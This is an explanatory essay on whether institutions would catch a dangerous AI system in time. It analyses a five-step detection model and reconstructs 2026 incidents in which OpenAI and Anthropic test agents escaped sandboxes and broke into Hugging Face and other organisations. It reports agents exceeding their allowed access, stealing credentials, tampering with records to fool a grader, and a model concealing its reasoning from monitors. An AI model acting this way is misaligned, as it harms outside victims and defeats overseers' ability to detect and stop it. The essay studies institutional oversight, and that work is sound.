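# Would Institutions Catch a Dangerous AI System Before It Escaped Control?

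## What the argument claims, and the five steps it needs

People who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about whether AI systems could escape human control, and part of the disagreement is about how people would respond to a dangerous system. Researchers who fear a loss of control mostly describe what a very capable system might do, while many who doubt it assume that people would intervene in time. On this view, engineers would notice that something was wrong and managers would switch the system off. If the managers refused, an employee would go to a regulator or a newspaper, and the company would have to stop. Forecasters often rely on this assumption without writing it down, which makes it hard to test.

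In its strongest form the argument has four premises:

- Capability grows by degrees. Before any AI system can do catastrophic harm, developers will have built weaker systems with the same faults.
- Those weaker systems will fail where people can see it, and at a price that people can bear.
- Almost nobody wants a catastrophe, and that includes the owners and staff of AI companies.
- People who have seen the small failure and do not want the large one have the means to correct the fault or to stop.

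If all four hold, institutions will stop a dangerous system while they still can, without anyone having to be unusually wise or brave. In *People will try to make ASI*, a dialogue about artificial superintelligence (ASI), a character named Bob makes nearly the same argument. He says that a takeover needs frightening capabilities, that small catastrophes will come before large ones, and that people will coordinate when the small ones arrive because no one wants to die.

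*Loss of control* is a state in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. It can be minor. For example, suppose an *agent* (an AI model that carries out a task over many actions, using tools such as a computer) keeps running for two days on a server that its owners want to shut down and cannot find. They have lost control of it, even if it does no harm. *Takeover* is a far larger loss, in which humanity's power to decide its future passes lastingly to one or more AI systems. Defenders of the argument can accept that companies will occasionally lose control of a system, provided that somebody regains control.

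To *catch* a danger is to stop it or bring it back under human control while that is still possible. Noticing it is not enough. A night guard who watches a burglary on a monitor and only records it in the logbook has not caught it in this sense. A *warning shot* is a failure short of catastrophe that reveals a larger danger early enough for people to act on it. A failure that comes too late does not count, even if it frightens people.

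### The five steps

Suppose an engineer at a *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, is checking why a training run used more storage than planned. She finds in the log that an agent assigned to speed up some test code copied a file of access keys into a folder it had no reason to touch. Nothing broke, and the test code did get faster. For the company to catch the problem, if there is one, five things must happen.

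1. A sign appears. The logging software must record file copies at all, and the agent must not have erased the record.
2. Someone recognises it. The log has thousands of odd lines, most of them harmless bugs, and the engineer must see that this one may be different.
3. She reports it to a person with authority. A colleague at lunch will not do; she has to reach somebody who can halt the run.
4. That person acts. The head of research has a launch in two weeks and must halt the run anyway.
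5. The action comes in time, which here means before anything has used the keys to get into another machine.

All five steps must succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 90% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have. The company then catches the danger with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that there is rarely only one sign. If a system gives three signs, each with an independent 59% chance of leading to a catch, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.41³, or about 93%.

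The result of that sum depends almost entirely on each sign having an independent chance of being noticed. If the engineer passed over the line because her team had grown used to agents touching odd files, she will pass over the next two as well, and three signs will help little more than one. In a *correlated failure* like this, several safeguards fail for the same reason, so having many of them helps less than it seems. The sum also covers only one system. If there are many capable systems, institutions have to catch every one that could take over, unless what they learn from the first catch protects them against the rest.

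Defenders of the argument can cite many kinds of safeguard, each of which helps with some of the steps but does little for the others.

| Safeguard | What it contributes | Steps it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams inside the developer | Run tests, read logs, take problems to management | Sign, recognition, report |
| Company boards | Can overrule or dismiss executives | Action |
| Professional duty | Gives staff a reason to speak up or refuse when the employer would prefer otherwise | Report, action |
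| Whistleblowers (insiders who report danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation) | Carry the report past a manager who blocks it | Report |
| Outside evaluators (bodies independent of the developer that test its models or investigate its incidents) | Look for faults that the developer missed or did not want to find | Sign, recognition |
| Regulators | Can demand information and order a halt | Report, action |
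| Press | Tells people with authority, and makes inaction costly for them | Report, action |
| Victims | Notice harm, complain and sue | Sign, report |

The list is long, but boards, regulators and newspapers can act only if somebody close to the system, such as an engineer reading its logs, notices something first. Victims can act without an insider, but only after harm has occurred. That is good enough for most products, but here it is good enough only if people can recover from the first serious harm. The danger can also keep growing while any of these safeguards operates, so the last step depends on how fast it grows compared with how fast the slowest person whose action is needed responds.

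### The case for expecting a catch

Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, gave a general reason for optimism. He argued that when people forecast disasters, they tend to underestimate how hard others will work to avoid them, an error he called *sleepwalk bias*. His examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, forecasts that resources would run out, and the Y2K computer bug. He thought that in most or all of these cases, a catastrophe could have happened if people had not acted with determination.

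Schubert gave two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interfere with it. People also don't keep predictions (what they would bet on) separate from warnings (what will happen unless somebody acts). A flat prediction of disaster moves an audience more than a warning does, because everyone assumes that somebody will act. If the prediction moves people to prevent the disaster, it turns out false, and the forecaster looks too gloomy in hindsight.

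A handful of averted disasters cannot show how often people sleepwalk into disaster. Readers of the post offered the First World War and the Titanic as counterexamples. Diplomats had more than a month to avert the war, and the Titanic's crew had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats. One reader suggested that a representative sample of past warnings and their outcomes would be a better test, but admitted that it would be hard to assemble. Schubert replied that he had never denied that sleepwalking happens, only claimed that people on average overestimate how common it is. He also acknowledged that people who work on existential risk may already have corrected for this bias, or overcorrected.

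Schubert later added a list of circumstances in which people are more likely to sleepwalk into a catastrophe, each of which would make one of the five steps fail. The catastrophe may arrive too fast. It may be hard to observe, or it may be unclear whether it is coming at all. It may be visible but not pressing enough to take priority over nearer worries. Conflict or free-riding may stop people from acting together, and the problem may turn out to be technically harder than they first thought. Schubert's examples of the hard-to-observe case were the financial crisis and, "possibly", AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of mental work). He therefore tentatively treated AI as an exception to his own optimism.

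Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the case for AI in particular in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025). They expect AI, like electricity and the internet, to spread over decades while people and organisations stay in charge of it, even if it transforms society. They doubt that a misaligned system (one that acts against the intent of its developer or user) would get far, because organisations do not give a system important decisions until it has done well at lesser ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it before it reached a position in which that fault could be catastrophic.

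They see further layers of protection behind these early trials. Auditors check a system before and during use. Monitoring alerts a person when the system's behaviour drifts, and automatic circuit breakers halt operations past a set threshold. The rule of least privilege gives each program only the access its task requires. Financial controls and safety regulations already apply to most consequential decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. They do not think these safeguards will maintain themselves, so they also want early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful events and protection for whistleblowers.

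The argument's best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Cruise deployed aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. The journalist Derek Thompson describes the historical pattern as an early period of safety chaos, after which regulation catches up.

The same essay contains cases that point the other way. A sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic looked accurate in internal validation, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers had evidently not expected anyone to have. Social media companies competed to build ever more aggressive recommendation feeds, and regulators were slow to respond, partly because researchers could not agree on which harms the feeds had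 caused. I take the first two cases as mild support for the argument, because testing missed the fault, users found it, and the resulting harm was tolerable. Social media is the worrying precedent, because institutions failed to recognize the problem despite plentiful signs.

Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim. They describe what they take to be the median outcome, attach no probabilities to it, and leave out military AI. They expect risk to come mainly from the use of AI and much less from its development. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, counts against that last assumption because it came out of a developer's own evaluation.

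They have since made a concession about the action step too. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026, they still prefer resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm, to restrictions on AI companies. But they call governments' record on resilience "underwhelming" and admit that "we are not great at normal policymaking". They are writing about misuse, in which people use AI to attack other people, but the agencies that have been slow to address it are largely the ones that would have to act on a system out of control.

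### The case against

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, based his objection on a 1968 psychology experiment, which he recounts in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but 10% of the time when they sat with two actors feigning indifference. People try to look calm while they check how the others are reacting, so each person sees only calm faces.

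Yudkowsky pointed out that a ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. People still leave when it rings, because everyone knows that everyone has heard it and nobody will look foolish for leaving. He argued that AI will only ever produce signs like the smoke, which somebody will always be able to explain away. Experts close to a breakthrough do no better at seeing it coming. In 1901, two years before he flew, Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years off. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists milestones that people once proposed as the alarm, including chess, Go and the Turing test. AI systems have since passed them without any wide agreement that AGI was near.

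This argument is about signs that AGI is near, not signs that a particular system is misbehaving. For the second kind, the normal-technology side has a good answer, which is that regulators can act once people can trace a harm to a product. A regulator could take away Cruise's licence without anyone agreeing on how close fully self-driving cars were. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay wrote that people obey fire alarms because schools drilled them to, which suggests that training could make people respond to unclear signals too. A developer could prepare in a similar way by deciding beforehand which log entries halt a run, so that the engineer would not have to risk looking foolish.

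Only the experiment remains as evidence. The engineer who noticed the odd log line sits among calm colleagues, much as the students did, so her situation is closer to theirs than a parliament's is. I would not apply the 10% figure to her, because the actors were pretending to be indifferent and she has a professional duty that the students lacked. The direction of the effect is still worrying, because students were less likely to report when more people were in the room.

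Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) argue that a clear warning may never come in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reason that a system capable of takeover would not make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down at the last second. Any visible disaster would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to build a bioweapon, for example, companies might say that the problem was AI in the wrong hands and that they must hurry to build better AI for defence.

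Learning from a failure also requires knowing what caused it. After fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions sent to land on the moon did so. When an AI model misbehaves, Yudkowsky and Soares say, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, and nobody finds out what caused it.

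Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. In *The Lemoine Effect*, Yudkowsky and Soares generalise from his case. They argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early and everyone else correctly dismisses it. Afterwards, nobody can easily raise it again, even when the technology has changed. In the example of the engineer and her manager, the first agent to copy a file of keys really was harmless, and the manager remembers that.

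The best reply draws on Schubert's distinction between predictions and warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares say they wrote to raise an alarm and get people to act, so their account of humanity ignoring the danger is partly a warning and deserves less weight as a forecast. Their evidence is also limited, because if people were right to dismiss the early alarms, as the Lemoine effect requires, those dismissals show little about how the same people would treat a system doing real damage.

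Governments also don't always need a disaster to take a danger seriously. They understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one, but they responded by building them. Alice, who argues against Bob in *People will try to make ASI*, likewise expects each sign of danger from AI to become a reason to build it before a rival does.

The two sides also disagree about how much time institutions have. Dario Amodei, the head of the frontier developer Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that AI was progressing "much faster than the policy process was built to handle", as Public TV reported. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that laboratories move fast but organisations adopt their products slowly, and that the pace of adoption is the one that matters. They are right if a system can do harm only after it is adopted, but not if it could do harm from inside the laboratory.

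### What makes a warning shot useful

Most failures would make poor warning shots. A good warning shot needs a plausible cause, meaning that present or near-future AI could bring it about; otherwise there is no point in waiting for it. It has to come while prevention is still possible. It should be visceral, so that people feel it rather than just read about it. It should also be sudden, because people get used to harm that grows a little each year.

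Cyberattacks show that an event's visceral impact can be far out of proportion to its technical seriousness. In 2015 attackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They damaged nothing physical, but the company shut down its pipeline, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House stepped in.

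Even an event with all four qualities can fail to produce the right response. It has to surprise people who were not worried before. They have to blame AI for it, which could be hard after an engineered pandemic, since investigators might never establish that AI helped make the pathogen. Their anger has to lead them to oppose further development rather than demand more defensive AI. And somebody has to have a workable policy ready.

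The engineer's log line meets almost none of these conditions, but it does not have to. Within a company, one person with authority can halt a run because of a dull, ambiguous sign. The conditions apply when a whole industry or a government has to change course. Optimists are usually thinking of catches within a company, while Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of responses by an industry or a government, which is one reason their arguments do not address each other. Catching a problem within a company is much easier, but it does not prevent takeover by itself, because a company that quietly fixes its own system leaves its competitors free to build one with the same fault.

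### When the danger can hide the sign

The comparisons with cars, trading systems and spacecraft assume that inspection does not change the warning sign. A corroded valve leaks whether or not an inspector is in the room, but an AI system may respond to the inspection. Training that rewards whatever passes the test can produce a system that behaves well when it detects a test and differently when it does not. The system does not need to be malicious to do this, but it must be able to tell when it is being tested.

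Narayanan and Kapoor call the problem *deceptive alignment*, in which a system appears to share its developer's aims during evaluation or early use but does harm once it has enough power. They grant that leading models have already shown some deception and call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine the inside of a model, which nobody can do with a human liar. Advances in AI improve both deception and its detection. Many defences, such as access controls, would limit what a system could do even if nobody had detected its deception.

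Their confidence rests partly on a prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. They thought AI would be much easier to control if this held. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, says their predictions about persuasion and forecasting are already false or soon will be. Persuasion matters beyond the warning sign itself, because people have to talk to one another to get from recognizing the danger to acting on it, and a sufficiently persuasive system could influence those conversations.

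Alice questions the detection tools in *People will try to make ASI*. She says a capable enough system might not reveal that it is dangerous in any setting where people could punish it afterwards. She also says a developer whose detector signals danger will be tempted to keep training until the signal stops, which may only teach the system to fool the detector.

Suppose one system in ten is dangerous, and a safe system passes a test 95% of the time. If a dangerous system passes only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 1%. If the dangerous system can recognise the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.5%. These numbers are invented, but in general, the better a system is at concealment, the weaker a clean record is as evidence of safety. Most of the safeguards would rely on that record.

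The gradualist has a good answer to this, which is that systems should deceive badly before they deceive well, and people will notice the bad attempts. This prediction has held up, since both sides cite cases in which researchers caught models deceiving them. What matters now is how developers respond. Finding out why a model deceives and removing the cause will help a developer with later models, but a developer who only trains away the visible deception can't be sure that no hidden deception remains.

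## The warnings inside OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI, the frontier developer that makes ChatGPT, had not asked them to. It was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a *sandbox*, a set of machines with no open connection to the internet. The agents got past that isolation, and people at OpenAI had seen agents do this before.

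On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, with dates for most of what its staff saw and decided. Several of those people were in roughly the same position as the engineer with the odd log line, so outsiders can use the report to follow the five steps through a real case. But OpenAI has a lot to lose, and outsiders can check only parts of its account. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter of 2 September that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for.

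### What staff saw in May and June

The earliest known trace dates from 20 April, when an agent wrote a file to an internal server that supplied software to the test machines. On 12 May, an agent left a note on the same server asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Others found the note, and the agents were soon using the server as a message board.

Around 26 May, two weeks after the first note, a team inside OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when their tests did not allow it. Some people had therefore recognised at least that agents were breaking the rules, but OpenAI's account of those days mentions no halt or escalation.

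Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, reported that OpenAI had known since late May that its models were reaching the internet, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reported much the same. A team at OpenAI did know, but nearly six weeks later the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI therefore seems to have lost this first chance at the report step.

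It may also have been the most valuable chance. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the dates from a talk OpenAI gave about the run-up to the attack in August at Black Hat, a security conference. On 11 June, OpenAI began training a new and highly persistent model that had access to the same server and the messages already on it. OpenAI blames most of the attack on a model of that description. Training rewards a model for results, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever produced them. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that agents had earned rewards after probing systems outside their task, and that they probed more often as training went on. If the team's observation had reached someone with authority within 16 days, OpenAI could have closed the message board before that training started.

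OpenAI disclosed that on 13 May one of its agents used a Hugging Face user's exposed credentials to look for a file. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that in September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that agents had also taken over two user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers, apparently to test them. He and others who reviewed the evidence stressed that nothing showed an actual breach. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called the activity a "clear warning sign" that could have helped to prevent the July attack. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May incident and had privately told Hugging Face about the new findings.

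On Saturday 27 June a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. The responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the server both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before, and they kept using those rights for another week.

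The decision was less strange than it looks now, because ExploitGym is a hacking test and an agent that scans a network is doing something close to its assignment. Judging whether the staff were careless would require knowing how many similar alerts they had rightly dismissed before. But they also knew that agents meant to work alone were communicating with one another and had found a way towards other systems. This chance failed at the action step, because the facts had reached people whose advice determined whether the run continued. One could also call it a failure of recognition, since those people had the facts but did not see what they meant.

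### An outage, a repair and a restart

The agents overloaded the server, which went down late on 4 July. The following day, responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised account with lasting access and changes that only an administrator could have made. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July they removed the shared login and blocked the weakness that the agents had used. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the maker of the server's software.

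This was a quick and competent response to a break-in. But the responders were repairing software, when the more important fact was that models had spent weeks finding weaknesses and sharing them with one another. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* likewise describes a company that locked the server down without yet understanding the scale of what it was seeing.

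OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again by a different route, and that afternoon they had a new message board. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that developers train away bad behaviour without finding out what caused it. In this case, OpenAI found the cause of the outage but not of the agents' behaviour. Staff acted firmly on what they thought the problem was, but they missed the chance because they had not recognised the real one.

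### The attack, and how Hugging Face noticed it

From 11 to 13 July, the agents moved through Hugging Face's production systems. They ran their own commands on 41 servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after running their first command on a single server, they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

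OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that the company's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test. The sign step therefore failed during the attack, although the evidence existed in OpenAI's record of the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out as text while they work. OpenAI also had software for monitoring such text, but had concentrated on models that write code for its own staff and paid less attention to research runs.

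Hugging Face did notice the intrusion. Its monitoring software gathers security signals from across its systems, and a language model separates the serious ones from the routine. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company credits that sorting, and the correlation of several signals, with exposing the attack.

Hugging Face did not notice the attack quickly. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the fuller report that Hugging Face published on 27 July, says that several layers of security produced alerts during the attack. Nobody raised the priority of those alerts as they should have, so the alerts were not connected while the agents were still at work. The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. They had been inside for about two and a half days, a figure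 also given in Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Most of that time fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

Hugging Face shut the attacker out without needing to know who it was. It fixed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also called in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

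Finding out what the agents had done was harder, because the log held more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face gave the log to its own AI agents, which did in hours what would usually have taken days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that these were Anthropic models. The team switched to a Chinese model that anyone can download and ran it on its own machines.

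Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after cutting the agents off. It said it did not know which model had powered the attack, or whether that model ran on a commercial service or on somebody's own hardware. Hugging Face had completed all five steps for its own systems, late but before the damage became irreparable, but it could do nothing about the source of the attack. OpenAI was still running the tests, and on 19 July agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

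### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

On 17 July, after a post about the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data had been affected. The post described a swarm of autonomous agents that seemed to run on a framework built for security research. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI's responders had found that agents in a hacking test had taken over one of OpenAI's own servers, but nobody appears to have connected the two incidents.

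At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, the monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on accounts connected to the software server. The alert was unrelated to Hugging Face, but it finally led responders to ExploitGym, and they began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

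On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and wrote to Hugging Face asking it to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same storage account. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) appeared that day, but the public did not know whose agent it was until OpenAI told them on 21 July.

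That promptness deserves some credit, though Hugging Face had already disclosed its part of the incident. Earlier in the year, agents took over a German wiki site. They stayed for several weeks, according to U.S. Senate (2026) correspondence. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, though unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks, according to Nolan (2026).

OpenAI took longer to shut down the models than to stop the test. By 23 July, it believed it had closed every workload using the family of models behind the attack, but it then found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July.

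The episode was a limited loss of control. OpenAI tried to cut the agents off from the internet on 5 July, but they were back online within three days. However, the agents ran on OpenAI's own machines, and staff were able to stop the runs when they decided to on 19 July.

### Where each chance was lost

OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, about eight weeks after the first observation, 23 days after the June alert and nine days after the intrusion began. Assigning each missed chance to a single step takes some judgement, especially for May and June.

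| Date | What OpenAI had to go on | Step that failed | Days until the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team sees agents on a message board and on the internet | Report | 55 |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to agents in ExploitGym | Action | 23 |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over a server | Recognition | 15 |
| 11 July | The intrusion begins, and no alert reaches the researchers | Sign | 9 |
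| 19 July | An alert leads responders to agents in OpenAI's own cloud | Timing: too late for Hugging Face | 1 |

OpenAI failed at least once at each of the five steps. Better sensors would have helped on 11 July, but they would not have ensured that the May observation reached someone with authority or changed the advice given on 27 June.

In the earlier illustration, three independent signs would all fail only about 7% of the time, yet the signs of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July all failed. One case is not enough to establish the true figure, but these failures do not look independent. In June the on-call staff seem to have taken the agents' behaviour for part of a hacking test, and in July the responders treated it as a security fault. Neither group asked why the models were behaving this way. OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not always fit neatly into existing categories of safety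 or security incident, which would make the three failures correlated. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave reporters a related explanation in July. Forlini quotes him as saying that models are now capable "in so many dimensions" that one can lose track of any single one.

OpenAI had another chance even earlier, months before the attack. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in the New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that two employees had emailed top executives, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that OpenAI added no security measures. A spokesman told the Times that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for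 them.

The reporters saw the messages, so there is little reason to doubt that the employees sent the warnings, but the employees' account of what followed is harder to check. They had apparently warned about weak monitoring in general, not about these agents or Hugging Face. Even so, the report step worked, because the warning reached people who could have acted. But those people had a launch to protect, as the head of research did in the invented example. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI industry, compared the episode to the Ford Pinto scandal in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* and called for new management. The two employees had asked for better monitoring of tests, and OpenAI now claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

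### What OpenAI concedes, and what it has changed

OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Signals do look clearer in hindsight, but that excuses the May team and the on-call staff more than it excuses the decision to resume on 7 July, because OpenAI already knew by then that agents had seized control of a server during a test.

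OpenAI also argues that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the activity. It deliberately ran the July tests without them to measure the models' full capabilities. It later repeated this kind of test with the instructions and software used in its public products. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI checked.

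Those results are encouraging about the products that customers use, but they provide little evidence about safety inside the laboratory. A developer that wants to know how dangerous a model is has to test it with at least some safeguards off, so the most capable models will keep running that way, as these agents did. During such a test, only the sandbox and the people watching it protect outsiders. In July the sandbox failed, and nobody at OpenAI knew for more than a week.

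OpenAI's new rules for responding to incidents address that gap more directly. The company is extending chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluation runs, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when the software detects something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the people on call cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building tools to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

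The company is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to escape a test environment. It wants to decide in advance which teams will join the response and who can stop a run.

The rules look well chosen because they would have required action at each missed chance. In May, the team that saw the message board would have had to escalate. On 27 June, the on-call staff had established that the alert was real, so they would have had to justify letting the run continue. On 19 July, they would have had about an hour to pause the run, which took them five and a half hours.

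But the claim that the new monitoring would have caught the July attack rests on a test against an incident that OpenAI had already studied in detail. The company says it improved its detection of such behaviour with the benefit of hindsight. A monitor that finds a known attack may still miss a new one. In late September, Frenkel and colleagues reported that OpenAI's latest model had got through new safeguards and onto the internet, and that a review of older records had found further cases that nobody had detected.

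### Was the danger caught?

By the definition used here, somebody caught the agents. Hugging Face shut them out without OpenAI's help. OpenAI stopped the runs within hours of tracing the 19 July alert, and the two companies established the common cause on the day they compared their findings. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot for us and the world", as ITPro reported. These events roughly match what gradualists predict.

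A less comfortable reading of the same facts is that people caught the agents only because the agents were not hiding from them. OpenAI found that agents had tampered with records of their work to fool the software that graded the test. They stated these intentions openly in their chains of thought, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. METR and Redwood Research, two outside evaluators that examined the agents' messages and reasoning, also concluded that the agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer, as Forlini reported in August. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an earlier passage in which Hugging Face interpreted the intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test. On either account, the agents had a narrow aim that did not involve human investigators.

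The agents were also conspicuous. They overloaded a server, and without the outage OpenAI might not have looked at that server on 5 July. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, most of which had failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's report, noted that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to the cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. He thought the agent had not been trying to break things. If so, the damage stayed small partly because of the agents' aims, for which institutions deserve no credit.

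Hugging Face's detection of the agents is the best evidence for the optimistic reading. Human intruders usually hide, and companies design their monitoring to find them. Hugging Face also reported having to separate the agents' real effects from decoy activity, so the agents were not entirely open about what they were doing. According to the letter on Senator Richard Blumenthal's website, agents on the German wiki may have impersonated the site's administrators and used anonymity tools to cover their tracks. The claim that the agents were not hiding from people is therefore too strong in general, though it fits their behaviour inside OpenAI much better than their behaviour outside it.

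The second reading is closer to the truth for OpenAI. Its staff missed or misread agents that were discussing their plans in plain text on the company's own server. OpenAI would presumably have been less likely to catch a system that hid its plans, though this does not prove that such a system would succeed. An agent that wanted to stay unnoticed would have had good reason to avoid overloading the server. On 19 July the agents also held credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and a system trying to stop its overseers from seeing its activity might have used them.

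OpenAI's current monitoring works best against models that write down what they are doing. According to the same U.S. Senate letter, when OpenAI launched its next model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, it disclosed that Astra was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it was aware of being watched. In July, the agents' deceptions were visible in the text they wrote. A model that leaves its deceptions out of the text would give the new monitors much less evidence, and might never trigger the page that starts the 30-minute clock.

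## How the other AI break-ins of 2026 were discovered

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its hacking tests for anything similar. By the next day it had found three cases in which one of its Claude models had broken into a real organisation. Over the following two months, the public learned of break-ins by models from Google and Meta, and of several more by models from OpenAI.

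The other cases help show whether the eight weeks OpenAI took to get from first observation to discovery was unusually long. For each case, the relevant facts are when the break-in happened, who noticed it first, how long that took, and when the public heard.

### Anthropic's search

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports three cases the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In each case, the model's task was to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's machine. The tests were supposed to be sealed off, but the machines were connected to the internet, and the models got into real companies' systems. The earliest case was in April and went unnoticed for roughly three months.

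Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the search, wrote to the three organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The report and action steps therefore worked well once the search began, but the sign had failed. The records existed the whole time, as OpenAI's did during the attack on Hugging Face, but nothing in them set off an alert. Anthropic later put each run at between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a person watching live would have had plenty of time to step in. The company accepts that live monitoring, or a more careful reading of the records, would have exposed the problem sooner.

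The victims had not raised the alarm either. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity. O'Neill and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that none of the three had noticed, and Anthropic said much the same in its own statement. But the company was still trying to reach the third, so the claim is firm only for two.

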